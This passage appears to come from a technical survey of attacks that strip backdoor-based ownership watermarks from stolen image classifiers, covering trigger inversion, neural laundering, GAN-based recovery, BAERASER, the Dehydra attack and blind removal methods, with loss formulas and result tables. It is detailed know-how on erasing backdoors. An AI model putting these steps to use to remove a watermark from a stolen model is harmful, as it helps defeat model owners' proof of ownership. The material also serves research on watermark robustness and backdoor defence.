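| Random wrong label | −0.91 | −0.10 | The other nine classes are equally likely, on average |
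| Uniform output | −0.81 | 0 | All ten classes are equally likely |
| Gradient ascent | −0.09 | −0.90 | Nowhere |

Training with true labels pushes the model strongly while it is wrong and less as it becomes right. The stamped images also train the model on its ordinary task, which helps clean accuracy. Random labels push equally hard at first, but similar images can receive different labels and pull the parameters in conflicting directions. A uniform output avoids that conflict but makes the model unsure about any ordinary image that resembles the recovered inputs. Lu and colleagues use a uniform output in their basic attack because it is more consistent than random labels. Once they know the target class, they switch to random labels, which they consider a stronger push and easier to train with than gradient ascent.

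Gradient ascent starts slowly because the gradient is close to zero when the model is confident, and its updates grow as it proceeds. The loss provides no stopping point. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tested gradient ascent on CLIP and found that one or two epochs could match the paper's own method when the trigger was known, but further training often caused a sharp drop in clean accuracy. With recovered triggers, gradient ascent frequently removed the backdoor but also substantially reduced clean accuracy.

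Chapagain and colleagues, who work on text classifiers, point out another weakness of gradient ascent. It moves probability away from the old label without specifying which label should gain it, so the trigger may start producing a different wrong answer. That is a failure for someone repairing a sabotaged model, but it is enough for a thief trying to remove a watermark, because a key that now produces "ship" instead of "airplane" no longer counts as a match.

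Whichever answer the thief picks, the training data should include ordinary images with their usual labels. The parameters that recognise the keys also help to recognise everything else, and a loss calculated only on recovered inputs does not protect the model's other answers. Lu and colleagues warn that unlearning recovered samples without such a constraint can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns something new. The risk is greatest with uniform outputs, random labels and gradient ascent, because none of them gives the model correct information about its ordinary task.

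### Laundering: resetting neurons before retraining

*Neural Network Laundering* was an early attempt to use these defences to remove watermarks. The thief runs the Neural Cleanse search on every class and assumes that the model has a watermark even if no class stands out. The thief then stamps the recovered patterns on clean images and compares each neuron's average activation with and without them. If the difference exceeds a chosen threshold, the thief resets the neuron by setting its incoming weights to zero. In convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, the thief resets an entire channel.

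Resetting also removes neurons needed for the ordinary task, so the last step retrains the model on clean images and on stamped images with their true labels. Some keys have no true label, so the thief also trains the model on the recovered masks, labeled as the class that looks least likely to be the target. If the class originally suspected of being the target later becomes the least likely one, the thief has to stop laundering, because further retraining could restore the watermark.

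The tests covered the Content, Noise and Unrelated watermarks by Zhang and colleagues, and the abstract images by Adi and colleagues. For the first three, the thief had only 0.6% of the training set, roughly 40 images per class. For Adi, the thief had 10.8%. The last column gives the watermark accuracy that the paper treats as the minimum for proving ownership, based on unmarked models. These are the results after one round:

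| Dataset | Watermark | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Watermark accuracy after | Minimum for ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Content | 99.90% | 98.34% | 0.01% | 1.5% |
| MNIST | Noise | 99.86% | 97.45% | 0.07% | 6% |
| MNIST | Unrelated | 99.92% | 98.33% | 15% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | Content | 90.24% | 87.65% | 1.4% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 89.01% | 84.14% | 0.5% | 4% |
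| CIFAR-10 | Unrelated | 89.77% | 85.34% | 16% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adi, added after training | 91.55% | 88.25% | 7% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adi, present from the start | 91.85% | 84.73% | 7% | 12% |

Every watermark fell below its threshold. The last attack reduced clean accuracy by 7.1 points, which would exceed Lukas and colleagues' five-point limit but satisfy Lu and colleagues' 90% rule. The paper proposes a looser standard, under which a laundered model is useless only if the thief could train a better one from scratch with the same data.

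The Unrelated results depend heavily on the threshold. On CIFAR-10, 16% of the keys still got their pre-set answer, which counts as removal only because the threshold is 52%. When the researchers added six classes of letters to the handwritten digits, unmarked models gave the target class less often and the threshold fell. It was then hard to get below the threshold by laundering with 0.6% of the data.

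Repeating the whole process helped for about three rounds. Further rounds kept lowering clean accuracy without further affecting the watermark, especially in complex models with little retraining data. One image per class was sometimes enough for handwritten digits but completely inadequate for CIFAR-10.

The success against Adi is puzzling because its keys share no pattern for Neural Cleanse to find. Recovering a trigger may have contributed little. The attack on this model reset neurons in the second half of the network, reset its batch normalisation (layers that keep activations within a standard range) and retrained it with 18 times as much data as in the other tests. Any of these steps could have weakened the memorised keys, and the published results don't separate their effects.

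### Recovering the pattern with a generative network

*Detect and remove watermark in deep neural networks via generative adversarial networks* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2021) replaces the fixed mask and pattern with a generator, a network that produces a separate change for each image. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish changed images from real ones. The generator is trained to make small changes that cause the discriminator to mistake the changed images for real ones and the watermarked classifier to misclassify them.

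The thief repeats this for every class and compares the average size of the changes. Across four watermarked MNIST models, each with a different target class, the average was between 7 and 8 for the target class and between 14 and 17 for the others. On CIFAR-10, the average size was below 8 for the target class and above 11 for the others. A threshold between 9 and 10 separates the target class from the others, but Wang and colleagues chose it using these same experiments.

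For the erasure step, they put the smallest recovered pattern on clean images, keep the true labels and fine-tune. They tested this on two watermarks, a white square and the word "TEST", both in the lower right corner and both with class 7 as their only target. On CIFAR-10 the recovered patterns didn't look much like the originals but appeared in roughly the right place. With 10% of the training data and 80 epochs, the results were:

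| Dataset | Watermark | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Watermark accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | White square | 99.59% | 98.67% | 1.0% |
| MNIST | "TEST" | 99.34% | 98.57% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | White square | 86.53% | 84.08% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | "TEST" | 86.11% | 83.44% | 1.4% |

The attack needs much more data than laundering does. With 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 1,000 images, clean accuracy for the white square was only 38.9% after 10 epochs and 65.9% after 80. The watermark had already fallen to 11% after 10 epochs, so most of the remaining training went into restoring clean accuracy. One likely cause of the low accuracy is that Wang and colleagues fine-tune only on stamped images. Overfitting is also likely with so few images.

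### BAERASER: a range of triggers and gradient ascent

A single recovered pattern may miss part of what the model responds to. BAERASER, which Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, designed for malicious backdoors, recovers a whole distribution of triggers instead. For each class y, it trains several generators that turn random noise δ into patterns. Each generator G has its own probability level ε and minimises the average over clean images of

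max(0, ε − F(x + G(δ))ᵧ) − ηH

Here F(x + G(δ))ᵧ is the probability that the model gives class y when the pattern is added to image x. The first term becomes zero once this probability reaches ε. H estimates how much the patterns vary, and η sets how strongly the loss rewards variety, which prevents the generator from producing only one working pattern. BAERASER keeps the patterns whose success rate over many images exceeds a threshold, which filters out those that work on only one image.

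To erase the recovered triggers, it minimises

α[ℓ(y, F(x)) − ℓ(t, F(x′))] + β Σₖ ωₖ|θₖ − θₖ⁰|

The first loss trains the model to predict the correct labels y for clean images x. The second loss has a minus sign, so training performs gradient ascent on it, making the model less likely to assign the old label t to triggered images x′. The sum penalises changes in each parameter θₖ from its starting value θₖ⁰. The weight ωₖ is larger for parameters that strongly affect the loss on clean images, so these parameters change least.

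Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of attack with triggers of three sizes, giving the defender 5% of the clean data. These are averages over the nine combinations:

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% | 0.9% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.7% | 1.2% | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
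| CIFAR-100 | 99.2% | 7.7% | 54.8% | 48.3% |

Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of less than 5%, but most of the loss occurs on the two harder datasets. On each, the average model keeps slightly less than 90% of its original accuracy. The clean images came from the same test sets used to measure accuracy, so the measured accuracy may be slightly too high.

A stronger penalty preserves more clean accuracy but removes less of the backdoor. For one CIFAR-10 backdoor, a very weak penalty cut attack success to 4.4% but left clean accuracy at 62.8%. With a very strong penalty, clean accuracy was 75.6% and attack success was 30.4%.

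One baseline fine-tunes the model using triggers from the earlier method that BAERASER's recovery step is based on. On CIFAR-10, it left attack success at 45.5% on average and clean accuracy at 71.1%, so BAERASER did better on both measures. The two performed similarly against simple BadNets patches, and the gap came from triggers that an attacker had optimised to be hard to remove.

### How much depended on a shared pattern

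These early attacks succeeded most clearly against watermarks whose keys shared one visible pattern and one target class. Wang and colleagues tested only this kind of watermark, and Liu and colleagues didn't test any watermarks. Laundering was tested on a wider range, but it left far more of the Unrelated watermark than of Content or Noise. When Lu and colleagues later ran laundering against ten watermarks on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clean images, it removed only Content.

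They also tested the recovery step separately, by giving their own erasure step patterns from an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. This removed Content with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but about 88% of Adi's keys and 97% of EWE's still got their pre-set answers (converted back from their rescaled scores). Adi's keys have no common pattern to recover, but EWE's keys share both a pattern and a target class, so those two properties aren't enough to make a watermark easy to remove. EWE's single source class, or its keys' similarity to ordinary images of the target class, could lead the search to a pattern that produces the target class without using the watermark. Unlearning that pattern would leave the watermark in place.

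## Recovering whole samples class by class: the Dehydra attack

The Neural Cleanse search failed on EWE and Adi because the patterns it returned were largely unrelated to the keys. Lu and colleagues found that the patterns looked meaningless and were similar whichever watermark the model carried. They concluded that the search had only found natural shortcuts in the CIFAR-10 task. Few owners train their models to respond to one pattern on images of every kind.

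Dehydra, an attack designed by Lu and colleagues, uses class-wise sample recovery. For each class in turn, it synthesises whole images that the model assigns to that class, rather than looking for a shared pattern. The aim is for some of these images to resemble the keys. Dehydra then trains the model to give different answers to the recovered images. Lu and colleagues first posted the attack in 2023 under the name MIRA, and published it as Dehydra at a computer security conference in 2024.

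### What a finished model reveals about its training data

A model can assign a hundred abstract images their arbitrary labels only if its parameters hold some information about those images. Dehydra's premise is that a thief with white-box access can recover part of this information.

The general technique is model inversion. The thief starts with an image of random noise, chooses a class, and adjusts the pixels until the model assigns the image to that class with high confidence. Alone, this produces images that look like noise, because a classifier also assigns many meaningless images to a class with high confidence. The thief therefore needs more information about what the training images looked like.

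Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, found such a guide in the batch normalisation layers that most image classifiers contain. During training, each of these layers rescales its incoming activations using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. It also keeps running averages of both, which the model later uses to classify images one at a time. These averages stay in the finished model and summarise the training data at many depths of the network. The paper's method, DeepInversion, adjusts a batch of synthetic images until the means and variances of their activations match the stored averages.

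To measure how much this helps, they trained a new network on CIFAR-10 using only synthetic images and the original model's answers to them. The original classified 95.4% of real test images correctly. With images made by plain inversion, the new network reached 13.6%, barely better than guessing. Penalties that favour smooth, natural-looking images raised this to 30.0%, and matching the stored averages raised it to 91.4%.

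The keys are training data too, so they affect the averages. A hundred keys make up only 0.2% of a training set of 50,000 images and would have a tiny effect if the model saw every image equally often, but owners usually show it the keys much more often than other images to make the watermark robust. Adi and colleagues put some keys into every batch, and EWE's training alternates between keys and ordinary images. Lu and colleagues therefore expect the keys to influence the averages substantially, although they don't measure this directly.

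### Recovering a batch for each class

For class c, Dehydra starts with a batch B of 250 random images x̂ and changes their pixels to minimise

Σ ℓ(c, f(x̂)) + 0.01 Σ ‖x̂‖² + 0.03 V(B) + 0.1 Σₗ (‖μₗ(B) − μₗ‖² + ‖σₗ²(B) − σₗ²‖²)

The first term is low when the model f confidently assigns the images to class c. The next two are the usual penalties for unnatural images: ‖x̂‖² grows with extreme pixel values, and V(B) adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In the last term, μₗ and σₗ² are the mean and variance stored in batch normalisation layer l, while μₗ(B) and σₗ²(B) are the values the synthetic batch produces there. The thief doesn't know which classes the owner used, so Dehydra repeats the process for every class.

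DeepInversion, which aims to produce realistic images, lets a batch contain many classes, as a real training batch would. Dehydra instead fills the batch with a single class, but still optimises the images to match averages taken over the whole training set. A batch of ordinary ship photographs would not match them, since the averages also reflect cats, lorries and the owner's keys. To get closer, the optimiser has to find images that contain other features from the training data but that the model still classifies as ships, such as a key labelled "ship". Lu and colleagues describe the method as greedily absorbing the information in the averages into one class, so that it doesn't spread across the others.

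Dehydra also leaves the last two batch normalisation layers out of the matching. Features in these layers are closely tied to the model's decision, and forcing them to match the overall averages would pull every image toward the centre of all the classes. Without this constraint, the images can cover more of the region that belongs to class c.

The recovered images often contained visible traces of the real keys. Images from a model with the Content watermark had dark shapes like the owner's text, and those from a model with EWE had white patches like the square EWE uses.

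### Finding the target class by adding noise

In a fixed-class watermark, all the keys share one target class, so nine of the ten batches recovered on CIFAR-10 are useless to the thief, and unlearning them only harms the model. Dehydra therefore tries to determine whether the watermark is fixed-class and, if so, which class is the target.

The clue is how stable the model's answers are. A model with a fixed-class watermark learns its target class from unusually varied examples, which include both that class's ordinary images and all the keys, and it sees the keys unusually often. Lu and colleagues guessed that its answers for the target class would therefore withstand more disturbance. They measure this with a score called SmoothAcc:

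SmoothAcc(X) = (1/|X|) Σ P[f(x + ε₁; w + ε₂) = y]

Here X is a set of images x with labels y, and w are the model's parameters. The random noise ε₁ disturbs the pixels, and ε₂ disturbs the parameters. P is the probability that the model still predicts y, so SmoothAcc is the average share of noisy trials in which the model predicts the correct label.

Lu and colleagues tested the idea on ten watermarked CIFAR-10 models, one per scheme, using 100 real images from each class and 100 keys, and drawing fresh noise 100 times per image. In the five models with fixed-class watermarks, the target class was much more stable than the other classes. In the other five, several classes were moderately stable and none stood out as clearly.

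They also prove a version of the claim for a much simpler model, a straight boundary between two classes whose examples follow normal distributions with the same spread σ. Suppose the owner adds p keys to the target class for every ordinary training example, and the target class then has spread s. The target class is the more stable one if

s > σ and 1 + 2p > s/σ

The first condition ensures that the keys make the target class more varied, and the second that there are enough keys to move the best boundary away from the target class, giving it more room. The number needed depends on how unusual the keys are. For example, if they are as varied as ordinary examples and their centre lies two standard deviations from that of the target class, the second condition requires about 16 keys for every 100 ordinary examples. That is far more than the keys' natural share, though an owner can raise it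 by repeating them. The proof also treats the ordinary examples and the keys in the target class as one broad normal distribution, although they form two clusters. The proof makes the mechanism plausible, but the experiments are better evidence that it occurs in real networks.

A thief has no keys to test, so Dehydra calculates SmoothAcc on the recovered batches. It treats the watermark as fixed-class if the highest class score exceeds the second highest by more than 0.4 on CIFAR-10 or 0.3 on CIFAR-100. For example, if class 6 scored 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and the next class scored 0.30, the gap would be 0.55, and Dehydra would keep only the batch for class 6. If the next class scored 0.60, the gap would be 0.25, and Dehydra would keep all ten batches.

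Lu and colleagues trained ten more models for each scheme and dataset, with new keys and different target classes. In every model with a fixed-class watermark, the target class came first. The thief's main risk is therefore misjudging whether the watermark is fixed-class at all. To see what such a mistake would cost, Lu and colleagues forced the attack to make it:

- When it treated Adi and AFS as fixed-class on CIFAR-10, about 94% of Adi's keys and 90% of AFS's still received their pre-set answers. The attack had unlearned samples from one class and left the keys in the others alone.
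- When it treated Content and Piracy as non-fixed-class, it still removed both watermarks, and clean accuracy was about 2.5 points lower than with the right choice.

This is why the threshold for the gap is set high. However, the less harmful mistake does more damage when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy by 7.4 points for Content and 5.2 for Piracy, which left both models with slightly less than 90% of their original accuracy.

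### Separating watermark features from ordinary ones

A recovered image of class 6 usually contains features of ordinary class 6 images as well as features of the keys. Training the model to reject all these features would damage its performance on its ordinary task, so Dehydra splits each batch into stand-ins for watermark data and stand-ins for normal data.

It does so by looking at which neurons respond. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, it divides the neuron's average activation over the batch by the standard deviation. A high result means that the neuron responds strongly and consistently, and Lu and colleagues call such neurons salient. When they compared ordinary images with keys, they found that each group had many salient neurons that the other lacked. They then counted how many of these neurons were also salient for the recovered images of class 6:

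| Watermark | Neurons in each group | Shared with ordinary images only | Shared with keys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 335 | 159 | 22 |
| Piracy | 380 | 261 | 0 |
| EWE | 290 | 149 | 60 |
| Adi | 219 | 112 | 67 |
| AFS | 198 | 101 | 63 |

Ordinary features dominate in all of them, as they did in the other five watermarks. A batch's salient neurons therefore mostly reflect ordinary images, so the recovered images that activate these neurons least are the most likely to resemble keys. Dehydra adds up each image's activations on these neurons and splits the batch in half, so a batch of 250 gives two sets of 125. It uses the half with the lowest totals as stand-ins for watermark data and the other half as stand-ins for normal data.

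Dehydra removed Piracy, which has 500 keys, by unlearning only 125 images. It did so despite the zero for Piracy, which means that the recovered batch as a whole shared none of the neurons that were salient only for the keys. Lu and colleagues argue that some individual images can still be close to keys even if the batch-wide statistics don't show it. The recovered images evidently don't have to match the keys one by one, as long as they activate enough of the same neurons. Piracy may also be a fragile watermark, since plain fine-tuning disrupted it too, though with far more damage to the model.

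### Two unlearning losses

The basic version of Dehydra skips both the search for a target class and the split. It trains the model to give every recovered image a uniform output while a set of auxiliary images x with labels y preserves the ordinary task. The improved version gives the recovered images definite new labels. For a fixed-class watermark with target class t, it minimises

Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + Σₙ ℓ(t, f(x̂)) + Σᵥ ℓ(r, f(x̂))

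The first sum runs over the auxiliary images, the second over the stand-ins for normal data and the third over the stand-ins for watermark data. The label r is chosen at random from the classes other than t. The second sum trains the model to keep classifying ordinary members of class t correctly while it unlearns the keys. If the thief has no auxiliary images, Dehydra drops the first sum.

For a non-fixed-class watermark, the loss is

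Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + Σᵥ ℓ(u, f(x̂))

The second sum covers watermark stand-ins from every class, and u is the class with the lowest SmoothAcc. Images recovered for class u are relabeled as the class with the second-lowest SmoothAcc. Lu and colleagues leave out the stand-ins for normal data here because the split between watermark and normal images is less clean for these watermarks. In the table above, the recovered images share many more neurons with the keys for Adi and AFS than for Content, so some of the supposedly normal images probably still contain watermark features. Training the model to keep its outputs on those images could preserve the watermark. Without stand-ins for normal data, a thief facing a non-fixed-class watermark has to provide some images.

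In both cases Dehydra trains for ten epochs.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Lu and colleagues tested Dehydra on a ResNet-18, a common medium-sized image classifier, with each of the ten watermarks in turn. In the main test, the thief had 1,000 correctly labelled images from the training set. The table compares improved Dehydra with laundering and with fine-tuning at a high learning rate. Each of the last three columns gives clean accuracy first, then the share of keys that still got their pre-set answers, converted back from rescaled scores.

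| Watermark | Decision threshold | Clean accuracy before | Fine-tuning | Laundering | Dehydra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 10.4% | 93.8% | 85.5% / 4% | 91.1% / 7% | 93.1% / 3% |
| Noise | 47.0% | 94.1% | 85.1% / 84% | 90.7% / 76% | 93.1% / 0% |
| Unrelated | 9.3% | 93.7% | 84.6% / 4% | 88.8% / 100% | 92.7% / 0% |
| Piracy | 19.7% | 93.3% | 66.1% / 5% | 83.8% / 52% | 91.4% / 6% |
| EWE | 4.5% | 94.0% | 86.9% / 64% | 91.1% / 43% | 93.3% / 0% |
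| Adi | 14.3% | 93.9% | 85.0% / 25% | 87.0% / 48% | 86.0% / 13% |
| AFS | 21.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% / 99% | 89.3% / 100% | 88.1% / 12% |
| EW | 13.4% | 92.9% | 90.1% / 98% | 89.3% / 98% | 88.2% / 7% |
| Blind | 14.5% | 91.2% | 79.9% / 23% | 86.3% / 54% | 90.1% / 8% |
| Mark | 13.8% | 94.0% | 85.8% / 26% | 91.1% / 91% | 88.5% / 9% |

Dehydra brought all ten watermarks below their thresholds, and every model kept at least 90% of its original accuracy. By the same standard, fine-tuning removed only Content and Unrelated. It also brought Piracy below its threshold, but the model lost 27 points of clean accuracy.

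Fixed-class watermarks were much easier to remove than the others. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points in all five of those models, and at most 6% of their keys still worked. Removing the non-fixed-class watermarks lowered accuracy more, by up to 7.9 points for Adi, which is more than Lukas and colleagues would allow. The share of Adi's keys that still worked also ended up only about one percentage point below its threshold. Blind is the exception, with a drop of only 1.1 points. If all its keys share one label, as Lu and colleagues report in their appendix, Dehydra may have classified it as fixed-class and used the gentler loss function.

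In the second test, the thief had only 2,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-100. Lu and colleagues count nine of the ten watermarks as removed. The Adi watermark survived, with about 31% of its keys still working, while clean accuracy fell to 80.4%. Lu and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-100 images activate some of the same neurons as Adi's abstract pictures, since both are unlike the model's usual inputs. If so, training that preserves the model's answers on such images would also help preserve the watermark.

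Some of the nine successes were narrow. EW finished at 13.0%, just under the 13.4% threshold, and its clean accuracy of 83.5% was a tenth of a point short of the 90% rule. EWE and Mark were each within one key in a hundred of being identified. A thief can't measure these margins without the owner's keys. Removing the fixed-class watermarks again reduced accuracy only slightly, even though the thief had no images from the model's own task.

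With no data at all, Dehydra removed all five fixed-class watermarks, and clean accuracy fell by at most 5.5 points. It therefore used half of the recovered images to erase the watermark and the other half to preserve class t. In a plot of the EWE model's internal features before the attack, the keys lay among the ordinary images of class 6, as EWE's design intends. The recovered images used to erase the watermark lay closer to the keys than those used to preserve the class. After the attack, the keys were outside the region for class 6, while the ordinary images remained inside it.

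### Which parts of the attack matter

The comparison in which Neural Cleanse failed on EWE and Adi also covered Dehydra's own recovery step and DeepInversion. Lu and colleagues left out the split and told the attack whether the watermark was fixed-class, and if so, which class was the target. The thief had 1,000 labelled images. These are the shares of keys that still worked afterwards:

| Recovery method | Content | EWE | Adi |
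|---|---|---|---|
| Dehydra | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Neural Cleanse | 6% | 97% | 88% |
| DeepInversion | 44% | 98% | 13% |

Only Dehydra's own method removed all three watermarks. Every row uses the same clean images and the same unlearning step, so ordinary retraining can't explain the difference. The DeepInversion row tests Dehydra's decision to fill each batch with one class. This decision matters a great deal for Content and EWE but makes almost no difference for Adi. Adi's keys are spread over all ten classes, so concentrating the recovered information in one class gains little.

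The same experiment shows roughly how much each refinement contributes. For Content, clean accuracy was 88.8% with the basic attack, 92.6% with the target class identified but the batch not split, and 93.1% with the full attack. For EWE, it was 89.0%, 92.5% and 93.3%. Most of the gain comes from identifying the target class, or from the new labels that go with it, and the split adds less than a percentage point. The split matters more when the thief has no images, because only the stand-ins for normal data then preserve performance on the ordinary task.

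Across the ten watermarks, the improved attack kept about four points more clean accuracy than the basic one. It was also better at removal, as the basic version got only six of the ten below their thresholds and left 29% of Blind's keys working. This supports the view that a uniform output is too weak a goal, although the two versions also differ in which samples they unlearn.

### Comparison with model extraction

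A thief could avoid the search by training a copy through model extraction. The thief's queries are unlikely to include the keys, so the copy may never learn them. But the copy has to learn the entire task from the queries, while Dehydra starts with a network that already performs it. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that extraction takes so much suitable data and computing that anyone with both would probably train their own model instead.

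How extraction compares with Dehydra depends on how many images the thief has. With 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, an extracted copy would have to learn each class from about 100 images, while Dehydra needs them only to keep a model with 94% accuracy from getting worse. With 33%, roughly the share that Lukas and colleagues allowed for attacks that modify a model, the thief has about 16,500 images, and a copy could be much better. Dehydra would gain less from the extra images because it has only a few points of accuracy left to recover. A larger collection therefore makes extraction more competitive, but it also makes honestly training a new model more competitive.

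Extraction also doesn't reliably remove every watermark. About 38% of EWE's keys still worked on the copies Jia and colleagues extracted, whereas Lu and colleagues reduced that share to about zero by attacking the stolen model directly.

White-box access also makes the two attacks harder to separate, because a thief who has the parameters can synthesise the queries. Yin and colleagues improved DeepInversion by favouring images on which the new network and the original disagreed. Their copy then reached 93.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any real images, about two points below the original. They didn't test whether watermarks carry over to the copy. EWE's might not, because a copy can't learn a watermark that its training images don't contain. Unlearning DeepInversion's images left 98% of EWE's keys working, which suggests that those images contain little of the watermark.

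### More classes, other networks and the cost of the search

Lu and colleagues tested Dehydra only on small image classifiers, and its success on CIFAR-10 didn't fully carry over to the others. On CIFAR-100, with 1,000 labelled images and a larger network, only Content, Piracy and EWE fell below their thresholds. The non-fixed-class watermarks show why:

| Watermark | CIFAR-10: keys still working | CIFAR-10: threshold | CIFAR-100: keys still working | CIFAR-100: threshold |
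|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 13% | 14.3% | 22% | 1.8% |
| AFS | 12% | 21.0% | 17% | 8.1% |
| EW | 7% | 13.4% | 20% | 0.9% |
| Blind | 8% | 14.5% | 14% | 2.7% |
| Mark | 9% | 13.8% | 18% | 1.3% |

Dehydra still made the CIFAR-100 models forget roughly four-fifths of these keys, but the owner could still prove a claim. An unmarked model with a hundred classes seldom gives a pre-set answer by accident, so a few matches are enough. The model with Unrelated still matched 9% of its keys, above the 3.1% threshold. The thief also had only ten images per class. The models with Adi and EW kept 86% and 83% of their original accuracy, so they would have failed the usefulness test as well. When the thief had no data, only Piracy fell below its threshold.

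On MNIST, Dehydra pushed six of the ten watermarks below their thresholds. For the other four (Content, EWE, EW and Mark), between 3% and 8% of the keys still worked. Their thresholds were all below 1%, so a single match in a hundred keys would identify the model. Dehydra erased about as large a share of the keys on MNIST as on CIFAR-10.

That is somewhat surprising, because the MNIST network has no batch normalisation layers. Lu and colleagues set the batch normalisation term of the recovery objective to zero, and the attack still removed all five fixed-class watermarks without any data, so stored averages can't be its only source of information about the keys. However, the MNIST network is tiny, and plain inversion may work much better on simple digits than on photographs. We don't yet know how well Dehydra would do against a large network without batch normalisation. Transformers, the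 networks behind most current language models, usually use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each input and stores no averages.

Results can also change with the architecture. When Qiu and colleagues ran Dehydra against eight of the ten watermarks on VGG16, an older type of classifier, 89% of EW's keys and 93% of Mark's still worked afterward.

Recovery takes more computation as the number of classes grows, because Dehydra has to recover a batch for every class before it can compare their stability. Finding the target class shortens the unlearning, but the search still covers every class. According to *Data-Free Knowledge Transfer* (2021), a survey of methods for transferring knowledge without the original data, synthesising images by optimisation takes hundreds or thousands of steps per image. Yin and colleagues used 2,000 steps for each batch of 256 small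 CIFAR-10 images. At that rate, one batch per class would take 20,000 steps for ten classes and two million for the thousand classes of ImageNet, whose images are also much larger.

Lu and colleagues suggest running the searches for different classes in parallel on several graphics processors and stopping each search early. They also describe how to recover several classes in one batch by calculating the match to the stored averages separately for each class. Batching uses the hardware better, but the thief still has to synthesise images for every class.

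## Removal without a recovered trigger

Trigger inversion and class-wise sample recovery both search every class for something that resembles the keys. A thief can skip this search and change the model in ways that tend to destroy any backdoor, whatever its keys look like. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu et al.) calls this blind unlearning. It may remove even a watermark whose keys nobody can recover.

Most of these methods disturb the model and then restore its performance on ordinary images, in the hope that the watermark doesn't come back. They work best when the model handles the watermark separately from its ordinary task.

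### Pruning and fine-tuning

Jia and colleagues saw this separation in a small digit classifier with one hidden layer of 32 neurons, which they watermarked using a white square in the corner of images. The keys activated a smaller, different set of neurons than ordinary digits did.

Pruning exploits this by deleting neurons that contribute little on clean images. Fine-pruning, a defence against malicious backdoors, prunes the network this way and then fine-tunes it. Zhu and colleagues measured its fidelity, which is the clean accuracy after the defence minus the attack success rate after the defence, divided by the original clean accuracy. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data, fine-pruning scored 82% to 92% against a backdoor triggered by reflections. On image classifiers from the TrojAI competition, with only about 0.1% of the data, it scored 71% to 73%.

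Fine-tuning alone is a weak way to remove a watermark because the model already classifies nearly all the clean images correctly, so the loss is small and training hardly changes the parameters. A higher learning rate makes each step larger, which disturbs the watermark more but also harms performance on the ordinary task. In Lu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a higher rate removed the Content and Unrelated watermarks but lowered clean accuracy by eight or nine points. REFIT (2019) limits this harm by penalising changes to the parameters that matter most for ordinary images.

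### Regularisation and extraction

A watermarked model has memorised a few unusual examples, and regularisation is a standard way to discourage memorising. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses regularisation to attack the Content and Noise watermarks and Adi's abstract images. The attacker trains the stolen model with a penalty that shrinks its parameters towards zero until the watermark fades, then fine-tunes it to regain accuracy. Both steps use labels predicted by the stolen model.

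They compared this with model extraction, using 20,000 to 30,000 queries. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with times in minutes:

| Watermark | Keys still working after extraction | Owner's training time | Extraction time | Regularisation and fine-tuning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 8.1% | 166 | 244 | 20 |
| Noise | 3.4% | 178 | 208 | 20 |
| Adi | 20% | 112 | 158 | 33 |

Extraction lowered clean accuracy by up to 3.7 points. Regularisation and fine-tuning reached the same accuracy five to twelve times as fast, and came within about one point of the watermarked model's accuracy when they ran for two to three hours. The copy that still matched 20% of Adi's keys would probably be detected, since Lukas and colleagues later put the threshold for that scheme at 15.0%.

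The thief in these tests had an unusually large supply of data, half of the dataset's training images. Shafieinejad and colleagues also decided when to stop regularising by monitoring the watermark accuracy, which a real thief can't measure without the keys. As a substitute, they suggest a second classifier that predicts from a model's parameters and activations whether it carries a watermark. After training on 294 small digit-recognition models, it correctly classified all 33 test models as carrying a Content watermark or not. But to build such a classifier, a thief would have to train many accurate models for the same task, which defeats the purpose of stealing a model.

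### Imitating triggers with random patches

In *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2020) observe that many watermark patterns cover part of an ordinary image. Their method, WILD, therefore fills random rectangles in clean images with noise and keeps the true labels. It makes ten such versions of each image to teach the model to recognise an object whatever is covering part of it.

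This wasn't enough to remove the watermarks, so WILD also trains the model to represent a covered image as if nothing covered it. It minimises

ℓ(y, f(x′)) + β·D(G(x), G(x′))

Here x is a clean image with label y, x′ is its covered version, and G gives the features after the last convolutional layer. D measures the distance between the two distributions of features, and β sets its weight. A watermark pattern presumably works by producing features strong enough to outweigh those of the object underneath, and the second term penalises such features.

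The table compares WILD with REFIT on CIFAR-10 when the thief has 20% of the training set, or 10,000 images. Each entry gives clean accuracy, followed by the share of keys that still work. The WILD results use a version that measures D with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between distributions.

| Watermark | Clean accuracy before | REFIT, learning rate 0.001 | REFIT, learning rate 0.005 | WILD |
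|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 91.3% | 90.6% / 96% | 87.0% / 4% | 89.8% / 8% |
| Noise | 90.6% | 90.4% / 83% | 87.8% / 2% | 90.5% / 1% |
| Unrelated | 91.7% | 89.9% / 100% | 87.5% / 22% | 88.9% / 16% |

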